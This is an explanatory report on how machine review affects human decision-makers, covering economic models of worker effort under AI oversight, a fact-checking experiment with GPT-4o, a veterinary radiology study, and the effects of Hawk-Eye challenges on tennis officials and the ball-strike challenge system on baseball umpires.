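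With the motivated person, a less accurate AI can be better for the organisation if the AI has the final say. The organisation's gain is then E + 0.9(1 − E)², which falls from 0.90 without an AI to 0.72 when E is about 0.44, and returns to 0.90 only when E reaches about 0.89. An organisation whose AI finds the answer 30 per cent of the time would therefore gain by making it less accurate. With the less motivated person, every improvement in the AI helps, because there is less effort to lose. Athey and colleagues prove more generally that a more reliable AI is always better if the person's interests differ enough from the organisation's, or if effort responds only weakly to the AI's reliability.

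They also consider an AI that recommends projects the person dislikes. A person who has the final say may then work harder to avoid falling back on the AI's choice. Miller (2020) reports Athey's example of managers who prefer to hire people who look like them. An unbiased AI could motivate these managers to read every application so they can still argue for their preferred candidates. The extra effort would not reduce bias in hiring. Letting the AI overrule the managers would address the bias but leave them with little motivation.

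### Paying people to watch a machine that rarely fails

When the machine goes first, the person's job is to catch its mistakes. Let p now stand for the machine's error rate, and q(e) for the probability that a person making effort e detects and corrects a given error. The final decision is right with probability

$$1-p\,(1-q(e))$$

One more unit of effort raises accuracy by p × q′(e), where p is the machine's error rate and q(e) is the chance that a person exerting effort e corrects a machine error. This gain shrinks as the machine improves. If the machine is wrong once in 100 cases, a person who corrects every error adds only one percentage point to accuracy.

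Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon (2025) call this result the human-AI contracting paradox. According to Wharton's *When Better AI Makes Oversight Harder*, they find that an organisation may reasonably respond by delaying a better system, relying on the machine alone and accepting some failures, or choosing a less reliable machine that keeps people engaged. The last response resembles Athey and colleagues' result, although here the obstacle is the cost of keeping people vigilant.

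As a simple case, suppose that q(e) = e, effort costs e²/2, and the employer pays a fixed amount for each correct answer. The worker then chooses an effort equal to p times the payment. To get an effort of 0.8, the employer has to pay 0.8/p for each correct answer, so the payment rises as p falls.

| Machine's error rate | Payment per correct answer | Accuracy with no effort | Accuracy with effort of 0.8 |
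|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 8 | 90% | 98% |
| 1% | 80 | 99% | 99.8% |
| 0.1% | 800 | 99.9% | 99.98% |

The effort costs the worker 0.32 in every row. Nearly all of the payment goes on answers that would have been right anyway.

Yin, Su and Li (2026), in *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox*, prove that this problem extends beyond a fixed payment per answer. If workers are risk-neutral and pay is linear in the number of correct answers, the expected payment needed to sustain a given effort grows at least in proportion to 1/p. For any other rule that rewards accuracy alone, they prove a weaker lower bound that also grows without limit as p approaches zero. For risk-neutral workers, this bound is proportional to log(1/p).

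These limits hold for a fixed number of tasks. An employer could offer a prize for completing a series of tasks without a mistake, and lengthen the series as the machine improves. In the example with p at 1 per cent, a prize of about 98 for 100 correct answers in a row would produce the same effort at an expected cost of 0.8 per task instead of 80. But the employer would need to know the right answer to all 100 tasks, and a worker who noticed an early mistake would have no reason to stay careful.

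Yin and colleagues propose planting test tasks instead. On a random share ρ of tasks, the employer, who knows the right answer, makes the machine give a wrong one and pays the worker a bonus for correcting it. In the example, effort equals ρ times the bonus, whatever the machine's natural error rate. With 5 per cent of tasks planted, a bonus of 16 produces an effort of 0.8 and costs 0.64 per task on average, plus the cost of preparing the tests.

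The method works only if workers cannot recognise a planted task without checking the answer. Employers can alter correct machine outputs, which is easy to do in bulk, but the resulting errors may look artificial. They can also reuse real mistakes that people corrected earlier, though a reliable machine makes few. Yin and colleagues report that in simulations their method, combined with a better choice of which tasks to send to people, cut the budget for a given precision by about 70 to 80 per cent. The simulated workers respond exactly as the formula predicts, so these results do not show how real people would react.

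Workers may also be able to choose whether to use the machine at all. *Delegation and Verification under AI* (Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi, 2026) models a worker who can do a task alone, give it to an AI and check the result, or give it to an AI without checking. Each additional task given to the AI has the same value, so the worker delegates either every task or none. A tiny difference in checking ability can therefore move someone from doing every task alone to delegating every task and checking the results. Automated review does not offer this choice unless the person secretly consults another machine before making the initial decision.

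Qi and Wang (2026), in *The Scaling Paradox in Human–AI Collaboration*, model workers who divide a limited capacity between effort on each project and the number of projects. A larger AI raises total output if workers judge it correctly, but over some range it lowers output if they overrate it, because they withdraw too much effort. People who overestimate how often a later check catches errors make the same mistake.

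### What changes when the person goes first

Part of the payment problem remains under automated review. If the person's initial error rate is m, the review's catch rate is η, and review never reverses a correct decision, the final decision is right with probability 1 − m(1 − η). This has the same form as the accuracy formula for a machine checked by a person. Motivating the person by rewarding correct final decisions becomes ever more expensive as η approaches 1.

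When the person decides first, the employer can also penalize reversals, because the person commits to a decision before seeing the machine's answer. Suppose the employer wants each avoided mistake to be worth 10 to the person, and the machine catches 99 per cent of mistakes. A penalty on mistakes that survive review would have to be 1,000, while a penalty on reversals would only have to be slightly above 10. A better machine makes the penalty on reversals more precise, because a reversal is then stronger evidence of a mistake. When the machine goes first, the person can copy its answer, so agreement is weak evidence of effort.

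Planted tests are also simpler in this order, because the employer can mix in ordinary cases with known answers and score the initial decisions without faking a machine error. However, extra effort is not always worth paying for, even when it costs the employer little. If review catches nearly every mistake, more care hardly changes the final error rate.

### An experiment on fact-checking

Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2025), in *Designing Human-AI Collaboration*, tested several arrangements with people who classified statements drawn from Wikipedia as true or false. In the first stage, in July 2024, 1,501 participants judged 30 statements each. They saw an estimate from the AI model GPT-4o of the probability that each statement was true. The researchers adjusted these estimates so that, for example, about 70 per cent of statements with an estimate of 0.7 really were true. Participants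 could also search the web. They earned 35 cents for each correct answer, and greater accuracy raised their chance of winning a further $20.

The researchers used these answers to calculate how often people were right at each level of the AI's estimate. They used the result to predict the accuracy of several arrangements. In September 2024, they tested the predictions on 2,000 new participants, who each worked under five arrangements in random order. The table leaves out the arrangement in which the AI gave only three levels of estimate, and adds the AI working alone.

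| Arrangement | Correct final decisions |
|---|---|
| Person decides without the AI | 68.9% |
| Person decides after seeing the AI's estimate | 72.3% |
| AI decides alone | 73.3% |
| AI decides confident cases, person decides the rest without its estimate | 74.7% |
| AI decides confident cases, person decides the rest with its estimate | 74.9% |

Effort fell when the AI was confident. In the first stage, participants spent about 40 per cent less time on a statement when the AI was certain it was true than when it put the probability at 0.5. In the second stage, seeing the AI's estimates cut the average time per statement from about 48 to 45 seconds. The share of statements for which people reported using outside sources also fell, from 69 to 63 per cent. Time fell by 7.0 seconds when the estimate was above 0.75, but by only 1.0 second when it was between 0.25 and 0.75, which was not statistically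 significant.

The lost effort made people's own judgments only slightly less accurate. Agarwal and colleagues estimate how often people would have been right using their own information alone. Seeing the AI's estimate lowered this rate by 2.7 percentage points for statements the AI rated as probably false, and by 0.1 points overall. These results depend on a model of how people combine evidence, and on time and search behaviour as measures of effort, so they could miss a loss of attention that changes neither time nor search.

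Participants' overconfidence in their own information reduced accuracy more than their neglect of the AI's information did. The researchers calculate that correcting the overconfidence would raise accuracy by 1.7 points, while correcting the neglect would add 0.1. When the AI's estimate was below 0.33 or above 0.69, participants would have been right more often if they had copied it. Of the statements they rated as certainly false, 29 per cent were true.

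The best policy in the framework lets the AI decide cases when its estimate is below 0.33 or above 0.69, and gives the rest to people along with the estimate. Most of the benefit came from dividing the cases between the AI and people. Showing people the estimate added 0.2 points, which was not statistically significant, because an uncertain estimate provides little information.

The experiment also provides evidence on whether a less accurate AI can lead to better results. If the fact-checkers had put in far less effort whenever the AI was confident, accuracy would have risen when the researchers made the AI's estimates vaguer. The researchers found no sign of this, but they cite an earlier experiment by Fabrizio Dell'Acqua (2022) in which more precise predictions cut effort by nearly 40 per cent and a less precise AI gave better overall results. Athey and colleagues' prediction can therefore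 come true, but only if people reduce their effort more than the fact-checkers did.

Sorting first has an advantage over automated review in a task like this. With GPT-4o, the recommended policy sent about 45 per cent of statements to people. If people had judged every statement first and the AI had then overruled them whenever it was confident, more than half of their work could not have affected the final decision. They would not have known which judgments those were, so any loss of motivation would also have affected the cases where their effort mattered.

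The division changes as AI improves. For the August 2026 version of the paper, Agarwal and colleagues recalculated the policy with GPT-5.6 Sol, a leading model in mid-2026. With web access, the model alone was right 86.4 per cent of the time. The best policy sent 13.9 per cent of statements to people and was right 86.7 per cent of the time. If people had decided every case with the model's estimate shown to them, accuracy would have been only 83.0 per cent. The calculation assumes that people would respond to the new model's estimates as participants did to GPT-4o's in 2024. The figures may also understate the model's accuracy, because 12 of the 20 apparent errors that the researchers examined came from wrong or ambiguous labels in the database.

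### Committing before seeing the machine's answer

Other experiments leave the final decision to the person and vary only when the machine's answer appears. For *Who Goes First?* (2022), Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues recruited 19 veterinary radiologists to look for 33 possible findings in each of 40 X-rays of dogs. Eleven saw the AI's results together with the image. The other eight recorded a provisional diagnosis before seeing the results, and could then revise it.

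The radiologists who saw the AI's results at once agreed with them on 91 per cent of findings, compared with 89 per cent for those who committed to a diagnosis first. The gap was wider when the AI reported that a finding was present, at 71 against 65 per cent. Those who committed first revised only 70 of 10,560 diagnoses, including about 5 per cent of those that disagreed with the AI.

Committing first protected people from some of the AI's mistakes but also kept them from using some of its correct answers. For findings on which radiologists usually agree, those who committed first were right 66 per cent of the time when the AI was wrong, compared with 62 per cent for the other group. When the AI was right, those who committed first were right 94 per cent of the time, compared with 96 per cent for the others. Overall accuracy was 90 per cent for those who committed first and 91 per cent for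 the others, a difference too small to confirm in an experiment of this size. The AI alone scored 94 per cent.

Earlier experiments with lay participants also found modest or mixed effects on accuracy. In Fogliato and colleagues' summary, one found marginal gains from asking for a provisional answer, another found no difference, and a third found that people relied less on wrong advice. Asking for a provisional answer therefore seems to have a more reliable effect on how much people defer to a machine than on how often they are right.

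Agarwal and colleagues estimate that the best possible combination of each participant's stated probability and the AI's estimate would be 75.3 per cent accurate, barely above the 74.9 per cent from letting the AI decide confident cases and passing the others to people. They conclude that asking for people's views first would add almost nothing in this task. But the participants had already seen the AI's estimate when they stated those probabilities. People who had to commit to an answer first might have searched harder or answered differently.

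The radiology experiment gives only limited evidence about effort. Both groups averaged about 190 seconds per image, although the researchers had expected the provisional diagnosis to add time. Times varied so much between individuals that the experiment could have missed a real difference. Both groups also knew they would see the AI's results before finishing, so comparing them cannot show whether expecting a later check changes how carefully people make the initial decision. Measuring that would require a third group who expected no AI.

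## Tennis umpires and Hawk-Eye review

Tennis provides the comparison group that the radiology experiment lacked, because Hawk-Eye measured where balls landed before anyone used it to correct officials. At several tournaments in 2005, it supplied television graphics and kept records, but the officials' calls stood. Players could first use it to challenge calls in Miami in March 2006. Almog and colleagues compare officials' initial calls in matches with and without the challenge system.

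### What happened after a challenge

Players rarely ran out of their two or three challenges per set, so officials almost always faced a possible correction. The International Tennis Federation's *Rules of Tennis* (2026) allow a challenge only on a shot that ends the point or when a player stops playing immediately.

Review could fully correct a wrong "in" call, but it could not resume a rally that a wrong "out" call had stopped. Under ITF rules, the chair umpire orders a replay if the "out" call hindered either player and otherwise awards the point to the player who hit the ball.

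Sometimes a line judge calls a shot out while the opponent is still running for it, and Hawk-Eye then shows that the ball was in. If the umpire thinks the opponent might have reached it, the hitter has to replay a point that looked won. Otherwise, the opponent loses the point after stopping because of an official's mistake. Either way, one player has a grievance about the umpire's judgement of whether the opponent could have reached the ball, which Hawk-Eye cannot settle. Almog and colleagues write that such rulings have often infuriated players. For officials, this makes the penalty for being overruled, r, higher for a wrong "out" call than for a wrong "in" call.

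Other parts of r changed less than one might expect. Television viewers could see Hawk-Eye's verdict both before and after 2006, so some public embarrassment already existed. For the first couple of years, tournament organisers did not use Hawk-Eye data to grade officials, so reversals did not directly affect their careers. Some officials also welcomed the system. Fischetti reports in *Working Knowledge* that umpires said it took a little pressure off them as shots got faster.

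### Recovering the original calls

The data cover 698 men's singles matches at 35 tournament editions between 2005 and 2008. Seven of these editions, with 109 matches, had no review. The cameras recorded about 474,000 bounces, most of them far from a line. Before review, officials made the wrong call on 0.6 per cent of all bounces, 14 per cent of those within 100 mm of a line and 33 per cent of those within 20 mm. The analysis therefore focuses on the 16,812 bounces within 100 mm.

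A crew of up to ten officials worked each match, and the chair umpire could immediately overrule a line judge's clear mistake. The records do not show which official made a call, so "initial decision" here means the decision of the whole crew.

Hawk-Eye's files contain where each ball bounced and who won each point, but not the calls. Almog and colleagues infer the calls from what happened next. They count a wrong "in" call if a player hit the ball out and still won the point, or if play went on for at least three more strokes. They count a wrong "out" call if every ball landed in but the last player to hit one lost the point, or if a first serve landed in, within 40 mm of the line, and a second serve followed.

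For matches with review, the researchers first had to undo the corrections to the umpires' calls. To do this, they linked 2,038 of 2,108 recorded challenges to points in the Hawk-Eye files. They tested the method by watching video of 43 matches containing 144 challenges. The method had linked 143 of these challenges to a point, and 136 to the right one.

The method may detect a larger share of wrong "in" calls in matches with review. Suppose a ball lands out, nobody calls it, and the receiver plays on and wins the point with the next shot. The rules above don't count that mistake. With review available, the receiver might have stopped and challenged, and the mistake would then appear in the challenge records. Part of any measured rise in wrong "in" calls could therefore come from better detection.

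### More balls called in

After Hawk-Eye review began, officials called more of the balls closest to the line "in." The table gives the estimated changes in percentage points, adjusted for ball speed, score, round and tournament level.

| Where the ball landed | Type of mistake | Change | 95% interval | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 20 mm out | Wrong "in" call | +8.6 | −0.1 to 16.3 | 0.052 |
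| Up to 20 mm in | Wrong "out" call | −4.1 | −11.4 to 4.0 | 0.256 |
| 20 to 40 mm in | Wrong "out" call | −7.7 | −13.6 to −1.3 | 0.028 |

Before review, officials wrongly called in about 25 per cent of balls that landed just out, and wrongly called out about 40 per cent of those that landed just in. The estimates imply that with review these rates were roughly 34 and 36 per cent. The 4.1-point fall in the second rate could easily be due to chance on its own. The evidence for a shift comes mainly from comparing the two sides of the line, where the change in the error rate just outside exceeds the average change in the two bands inside by 14.5 points (p = 0.034).

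If officials had only changed how much care they took, both kinds of mistake should have become more common or both should have become rarer. A rise in one and a fall in the other suggests that the decision threshold moved.

Before review, officials may have been too ready to call balls out. They made 8.3 wrong "out" calls and 5.6 wrong "in" calls per 100 bounces within 100 mm of a line. Almog and colleagues cite an earlier study of Wimbledon that found the same imbalance, which fits a known illusion in which a moving object appears further along its path than it is. With review, the figures were 6.3 and 6.2. Officials could have shifted because they wanted to avoid arguments, or because they had learned from the screen that they were calling too many balls out.

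### How far the comparison can be trusted

Review was not randomly assigned to tournaments. Six of the seven editions without it took place in 2005 and the seventh was Queen's Club in 2006, so the comparison is almost entirely between an earlier and a later period. Anything else that changed in those years could have affected the calls. A senior official told Almog and colleagues that umpires' training, assessment and positions stayed the same, as did the pool of umpires. Controlling for shot type, a more detailed measure of ball speed and player identity reduces the 14.5-point difference only to 13.6 points.

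A stricter test compares each event with and without review, using only the six events that appear in the data both ways. The difference falls to 10.2 points, with a p-value of 0.152, so a difference that large could plausibly arise by chance. Leaving out one event at a time gives estimates between 7.7 and 12.5 points, but 17 tournament editions are too few to establish the effect.

The estimate from the six events may be smaller partly because they include no 2008 tournaments. The shift was larger from mid-2007 to 2008 than in the first year and a half of review. A gradual shift could mean that officials needed time to adapt, or that something unrelated to review was slowly changing how they made calls.

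*Play it again! A Natural Experiment on Definitivity Avoidance* (Bassetti, Bonini and colleagues, 2020) supports the same conclusion with a better control group but a less direct measure. Three Grand Slam tournaments introduced review only on their main courts, so the study compared the share of points won by aces (valid serves that the receiver fails to touch) on courts with and without review. It also compared matches between the same pairs of players. In 2007 and 2008 the share rose by about 1 to 1.5 percentage points on the review courts, compared with an average share of about 7.5 per cent across the whole sample. Clay courts, where officials could already inspect the ball's mark, served as a further control.

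These figures describe final decisions, so if an official wrongly called a serve out and Hawk-Eye corrected the call, the serve counts as an ace even if the official's behaviour never changed. The increase is two or three aces in an average match of 221 points, while Bassetti and colleagues estimate that review reversed at most 1 to 1.6 serve calls per match. Corrections could therefore explain a large part of the increase.

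Bassetti and colleagues attribute the rise in aces to officials' reluctance to make the call that decides a point. An ace gives the server the point, whereas calling a first serve out only leads to a second serve. If players can challenge, neither call is final, so the official has less reason to avoid awarding the ace. During a rally, however, an "out" call ends the point, so this theory predicts more "out" calls once players can challenge them. Almog and colleagues instead found a shift towards "in" on rally shots as well as serves, which fits better with officials avoiding the trouble caused by a reversed "out" call.

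### Responses to earlier reversals

Officials also changed their calls during a match in response to earlier challenges. They were an estimated 11.5 percentage points more likely to call later balls in after Hawk-Eye had reversed an "out" call than after it had upheld one (p = 0.004). They were an estimated 6.7 points more likely to call later balls out after it had reversed an "in" call than after it had upheld one (p = 0.078). Both comparisons are between challenged calls, so the differences come from the reversal and not the challenge itself.

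Officials would behave this way if they had just learned that their judgement was slightly off, or if they wanted to avoid the same embarrassment twice. A stronger reaction to reversed "out" calls than to reversed "in" calls would support the explanation based on contentious rulings, but the evidence is mixed. In one specification, each additional reversal widens the gap between the two reactions by 8.9 points (p = 0.032). In a more flexible specification, with separate effects for one, two and three or more reversals, the gap is not statistically significant (p = 0.254). When Almog and colleagues subtract the effects of upheld challenges, the gap is 4.9 points (p = 0.363).

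Umpires' reactions to reversals within a match probably don't account for the general move towards "in". Review corrected 297 wrong "in" calls and 192 wrong "out" calls within 100 mm of a line. Umpires reacted less strongly to reversals of "in" calls, but these were more common, so on these estimates the two effects roughly cancel. Expectations about future reversals, or learning that carried over from match to match, are more likely causes.

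### Did the officials take less care?

For balls landing within 100 mm of a line, the share of wrong initial calls fell by 1.1 percentage points (standard error 0.8), so the true change could plausibly be anywhere from a fall of 2.7 points to a rise of 0.5. If other conditions stayed the same, umpires are unlikely to have become much less accurate, but the data can't confirm that they improved. The average also combines quite different results.

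| | Within 20 mm | 20 to 100 mm | All within 100 mm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serves | +7.3 | −1.7 | 0.0 |
| Other shots | −3.1 | −2.0 | −2.3 |

Mistakes between 20 and 100 mm from the line are more likely to come from a lapse of attention, because an alert official gets most of those calls right. These mistakes became rarer for both serves and other shots, whereas effort crowd-out would have made them more common. Officials also had more scope to improve on other shots by concentrating harder, because those shots are slower than serves but their landing spots are harder to predict.

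The closest serves are the exception, with officials' error rate rising by 7.3 percentage points from about 32 per cent. Kellogg Insight's *AI Has Entered the Court. Is This Changing Umpires’ Calls?* (2024) reports the researchers' explanation that officials were already watching serves very closely and had little room to improve. A change of threshold could then add mistakes without any loss of attention. Less care could also produce more mistakes, but it would be odd for officials to relax only on the hardest calls while improving on easier ones.

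Applying the signal detection formulas to all bounces within 100 mm gives a similar result. Sharpness, d′, rises from 2.19 to 2.30, while the threshold measure c moves from +0.06 to −0.04, towards calling balls "in". The increase in sharpness is less than twice its standard error, even before allowing for the similarity of calls within a match. In their February 2025 version, Almog and colleagues also compared how quickly officials' calls changed from "out" to "in" as balls landed further inside the line. The curves with and without review were about equally steep near the line, so officials seem to have seen the closest balls no better than before.

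Nobody measured attention directly. The drop in mistakes on the easier calls could have come from officials concentrating harder, learning from the corrections or benefiting from some other change after 2005. The results are evidence against a large fall in effort, but they don't show that effort rose.

Tennis was also a mild test of crowd-out, because the catch rate was low. Officials made about three wrong calls per match within 100 mm of a line, and review corrected fewer than one of them. The catch rate η was 34 per cent for wrong "in" calls, 22 per cent for wrong "out" calls and 28 per cent overall, so even an official who did not mind being overruled would have kept 72 per cent of the original reason to be careful. Officials could have relied much more on a machine that caught nearly every mistake.

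### The psychological cost of being overruled

The paper's main claim has changed. An earlier version, *AI Oversight and Human Mistakes* (2024), reported that umpires made fewer mistakes overall and attributed this to the psychological burden of being overruled. The researchers estimated that burden with a model of rational inattention, in which people choose how much attention to give a decision by weighing the effort against the value of being right. They concluded that umpires cared twice as much about wrong "out" calls once review existed.

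The February 2025 version, *Human Responses to AI Oversight*, revised that figure to 37 per cent. Its model first uses the matches without review to estimate how burdensome attention was for officials. It then estimates the penalty for being overruled that would explain their calls with review. If the penalty for an uncorrected mistake is w = 1, the estimated penalty for being overruled is r = 1.37 for a wrong "out" call and r = 0.90 for a wrong "in" call. The second figure is not reliably different from 1. In the model, review raises the value of effort when r exceeds w, so officials had more reason to avoid wrong "out" calls and about the same reason as before to avoid wrong "in" calls.

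The 37 per cent applies only to mistakes that review reversed. The 2025 version assumed that review reversed 45 per cent of wrong "out" calls, so the average cost of such a call rose by about 17 per cent. The November 2026 version puts the share reversed at 22 per cent. With that share and the rest of the calculation unchanged, r would have to be about 1.8 to explain the same behaviour. The size of the psychological cost is therefore quite uncertain.

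The newer catch rates also suggest another reason for the change of threshold. Players got wrong "in" calls corrected more often than wrong "out" calls, so an official who did not mind being overruled (r = 0) would expect to lose 0.66 from a wrong "in" call and 0.78 from a wrong "out" call. That official would lean towards "in", but would also have less reason to take care overall, and the data show no general loss of accuracy. A dislike of being overruled helps to explain why accuracy held up, though learning could explain that too.

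In the 2026 version, Almog and colleagues still estimate that overall mistakes fell by 1.1 points, but they calculate the standard error from differences between tournament editions and cannot distinguish the fall from zero. Their main claim is now about which mistakes officials made. The claim that review made officials more accurate has much less support than the 2024 version suggested.

### The return on review

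Review improved the final decisions, regardless of how the officials' own accuracy changed. Daniel Martin, one of the researchers, told Kellogg Insight that the final decisions were "way better" than before. Almog and colleagues ask how wrong a tournament organiser deciding whether to buy the system would have been to assume that officials would keep making the same mistakes. The table shows wrong calls per 100 bounces within 100 mm of a line, calculated from raw totals.

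| | Final wrong "in" calls | Final wrong "out" calls | All final mistakes | Mistakes corrected by review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No review | 5.6 | 8.3 | 13.9 | 0 |
| Review, officials unchanged | 3.7 | 6.5 | 10.2 | 3.7 |
| Review, officials as observed | 4.1 | 4.9 | 9.0 | 3.4 |

The middle row applies the observed catch rates to the mistakes that officials made before review. On that basis, the organiser would have expected 3.68 fewer final mistakes per 100 calls. The actual reduction was 4.86, so about a quarter of the gain came from the change in initial calls. That share is uncertain because it depends on the fall in overall mistakes, which the statistical analysis can't distinguish from zero.

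The calculation also treats the two kinds of mistake as equally bad. Let an uncorrected wrong "out" call cost the organisation 1 and an uncorrected wrong "in" call cost v. The benefit per 100 calls is then

$$1.89v + 1.79 \ \text{ if officials had not changed}, \qquad 1.50v + 3.36 \ \text{ as observed}$$

The officials' response prevented more wrong "out" calls but left more wrong "in" calls standing. With this response, review is as valuable as the organiser would have predicted when v is about 4. Above that, it is less valuable than predicted but still better than no review.

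A ratio of four seems high for tennis, where either mistake usually affects one point, but it is easier to imagine in medicine or law. David Almog gives Kellogg Insight the example of a bail judge whose decisions to release defendants an algorithm might overturn. The judge might respond by releasing fewer people, and wrongly detaining someone may do far more harm than the organisation accounted for when it bought the software.

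The result also depends on the remedy cost k. Suppose a corrected wrong "in" call leaves no further loss, while a corrected wrong "out" call still causes half the loss of an uncorrected one, because of the argument and the lost rally. With v = 1, the benefit of review falls from 3.68 to 2.79 without the officials' response, and from 4.86 to 4.19 with it. Officials avoided some of the mistakes that were awkward to repair, so a higher k makes their response more valuable. The ratio at which the ranking reverses rises from about 4 to 4.6.

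Fischetti reported that Hawk-Eye cost $40,000 to $50,000 per court per week in 2007. Matches in the study had about 24 bounces within 100 mm of a line. If a court hosted 20 matches in a week, review would have prevented about 23 final mistakes, at roughly $1,900 each. An organiser who assumed that officials would make calls as they had before review would have expected it to prevent about 18, at $2,500 each. Hawk-Eye also had benefits beyond accuracy, since sponsors such as Canon and Sony offered to cover some of the expense and fans enjoyed the challenges.

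Even with review, 9 per cent of final calls within 100 mm of a line were wrong. Hawk-Eye's inventor, Paul Hawkins, told Fischetti that the system could call every shot live with a few adjustments, but that nobody was asking for this because it might make the game too sterile. Wimbledon had adopted automated calls by 2025. City St George's' *You still cannot be serious!* notes that 80 former line judges stayed on as court assistants with no say in the calls, and that players had no immediate remedy when the system failed. At Wimbledon in 2026, players could request video review of some of the chair umpire's remaining decisions, such as whether a ball had bounced twice. Sky Sports' *Wimbledon video review technology will be available on six courts* (2026) reports that requests were unlimited.

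## Baseball umpires and the 2026 ball-strike challenge system

In baseball, a pitcher throws the ball past a batter to a catcher. If the batter doesn't swing, the umpire behind the catcher calls the pitch a strike or a ball. It is a strike if it passes through the strike zone, an imaginary area above home plate, the flat marker beside the batter. A third strike puts the batter out, and a fourth ball lets the batter walk to first base.

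Under the 2026 system, the batter, pitcher or catcher can challenge the umpire's call immediately by tapping their helmet. A stadium screen then shows where cameras tracked the pitch, and the result is binding. Each team starts with two challenges and loses one only if the challenge fails. The system's strike zone is an upright rectangle at the middle of home plate, 17 inches wide. It runs from 27 to 53.5 per cent of the batter's height, or about 19 to 39 inches above the ground for a six-foot batter. A pitch is a strike if any part of the ball touches the rectangle.

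Correcting a mistake is simpler in baseball than in tennis. A ball becomes a strike or a strike becomes a ball, and play usually continues from the corrected count. The remedy cost k is therefore low for both kinds of mistake, and umpires don't have the reason tennis officials have to avoid one kind of reversal.

Reversals are still public. At a tryout for aspiring umpires, one candidate told Michigan Public (2025), "You don't want to be up on a big screen." But videos of umpires' worst calls were already circulating almost daily, so the challenge system added to an existing embarrassment.

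### Which mistakes players challenge

Lee and colleagues report that in 1,974 games up to 24 August 2026, players made 8,447 challenges, about 4.3 per game, and the machine overturned 53.6 per cent of the challenged calls. Blum (2026) reports a full-season figure of 54 per cent in *Robot umpires flip 54% of challenged calls in ABS debut*. Players mostly challenge calls that look wrong, so umpires are far more accurate across all calls than on challenged ones.

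Pipping-Gamón, Sissman and colleagues (2026), in *Challenge or Pass?*, counted 2,468 reversals among 143,126 reviewable calls in the 983 games after the mid-season break, so review corrected about 1.7 calls per 100. *The MLB's Automated Ball-Strike System* (2025) reports that challenges in an earlier trial corrected roughly a fifth of all mistakes and left about 5.5 wrong calls per 100. If umpires made mistakes at the same rate in 2026, the catch rate η was about 25 per cent, close to the 28 per cent in tennis.

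Published accuracy scores don't show whether umpires improved in 2026. Umpire Scorecards, a site that grades umpires, adopted the machine's strike zone that year and dropped its tolerance for very close pitches, according to its *Automated Balls and Strikes*. The site estimated that dropping the tolerance would add 1.5 recorded mistakes per 100 pitches, almost as many as review corrected, even if umpires called every pitch as before.

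The catch rate also differs between wrongly called strikes and wrongly called balls. Only the batter has a reason to challenge a called strike, and only the pitcher and catcher have a reason to challenge a called ball. Lee and colleagues looked at wrong calls on pitches one to three inches from the edge of the zone, when the team still had a challenge left. Batters challenged roughly 19 to 30 per cent of the wrongly called strikes, and pitchers and catchers challenged 31 to 65 per cent of the wrongly called balls. Catchers' challenges also succeeded far more often than batters' over the season, according to Blum.

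Catchers probably have a better view of the pitch than batters. Pipping-Gamón and colleagues estimate the error in players' challenge decisions at 2.9 inches for the batting side and 1.8 inches for the fielding side. These figures include both errors in judging the pitch's location and inconsistency about when to challenge.

Players also consider what a reversal is worth. If q is the chance of success, G the gain from a reversal in expected runs, and C the future value of a challenge, the team should challenge when

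$$qG > (1-q)C$$

Baseball Savant's *ABS Metrics Documentation* gives a break-even chance of 40 per cent for a reversal worth 0.3 runs, which implies that a challenge is worth 0.2 runs. When Starling Marte of Kansas City took a called third strike that ended an inning with two runners on base, a reversal would have been worth 0.78 runs, so at that value he needed only a 20 per cent chance of success to justify a challenge. Marte did not challenge, although the pitch was outside the zone. Nathaniel Lowe of Cincinnati successfully challenged a first-pitch strike when a reversal was worth only 0.03 runs, which would have required 86 per cent confidence to justify.

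Pipping-Gamón and colleagues calculate that players could have recovered about 19 per cent more runs by challenging more often and accepting a lower success rate. Teams may already be moving in that direction. Challenges rose from 4.2 per game before the mid-season break to 4.6 afterwards, and the Associated Press article *Hitters are winning more challenges in postseason, teams are challenging more overall* (2026) reports a further increase in the playoffs. Umpires may therefore have a larger share of their mistakes caught in later seasons, even if the cameras don't change.

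Because teams decide which calls to challenge, their skill at challenging also affects who benefits. Blum reports that Cincinnati gained a net 16.8 runs from challenges over the season, while Cleveland lost a net 13.4. Two teams that suffer the same umpiring mistakes can therefore have different numbers of them corrected.

### Umpires called a smaller zone

Lee and colleagues analysed 4,114,256 called pitches from 2015 to August 2026, made by 141 umpires. For each edge of the zone, they estimated the threshold α at which calls change from ball to strike and the width σ over which that change occurs. These estimates use 842,456 pitches within three inches of one edge and well inside the others.

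Umpires were already improving before 2026, so comparing that season only with 2025 would have been misleading. *On the Association of Umpire Performance with Age and Experience in MLB* cites research showing that their accuracy rose steadily from 2008 to 2023, while the league tracked pitches and gave umpires feedback. Lee and colleagues therefore fitted a straight line to the seasons from 2015 to 2025 and compared 2026 with the line's forecast.

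Umpires called a smaller strike zone than forecast. The point at which a pitch was equally likely to be called a ball or a strike moved inwards at the bottom, inside and outside edges, and for the zone as a whole (p < 0.05 in each case). The top edge stayed within its predicted range. The largest differences from the forecast were at the bottom and outside edges, where umpires had previously called strikes furthest beyond the machine's zone. Sharpness stayed close to its forecast at every edge.

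If umpires had taken less care because players could correct them, their calls near the edge of the strike zone should have become less consistent, raising σ above its forecast. Greater care should have lowered σ below the forecast. If the threshold moves while σ stays on trend, that is better evidence that umpires changed which pitches they were willing to call strikes than that they changed how hard they tried.

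Umpires seem able to vary their effort. Dankelson (2021) describes research on more than 26,000 games in which umpires appeared to use up attention as the game went on and to pay more attention to important calls. But the catch rate was about as low as in tennis, so any effect on sharpness might be small, and a forecast based on 11 seasons could miss it. The sample also leaves out pitches more than three inches from an edge, where a wrong call is more likely to come from a lapse of attention.

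Mistakes on two types of pitch show how the threshold and the older trend combined. In this table, a mistake is any call that disagrees with the machine's 2026 zone, and all figures are for pitches near an edge.

| | Outside the zone but called a strike | Inside the zone but called a ball | σ, in inches |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four-seam fastball, 2015–25 | 41.9% | 15.3% | 1.00 |
| Four-seam fastball, 2026 | 25.0% | 15.4% | 0.82 |
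| Changeup, 2015–25 | 40.8% | 13.3% | 0.95 |
| Changeup, 2026 | 20.2% | 18.1% | 0.85 |

An inward shift alone would have reduced wrongly called strikes but increased wrongly called balls. By the signal detection formulas, if umpires had told balls from strikes on fastballs no better than their 2015–25 average, cutting wrongly called strikes to 25 per cent would have raised wrongly called balls to about 29 per cent. The actual rate stayed near 15 per cent because umpires had become better at telling the two apart over the years. Much of the improvement over the 2015–25 average therefore came from a trend that began before review. Wrongly called balls did rise on changeups, which are slower.

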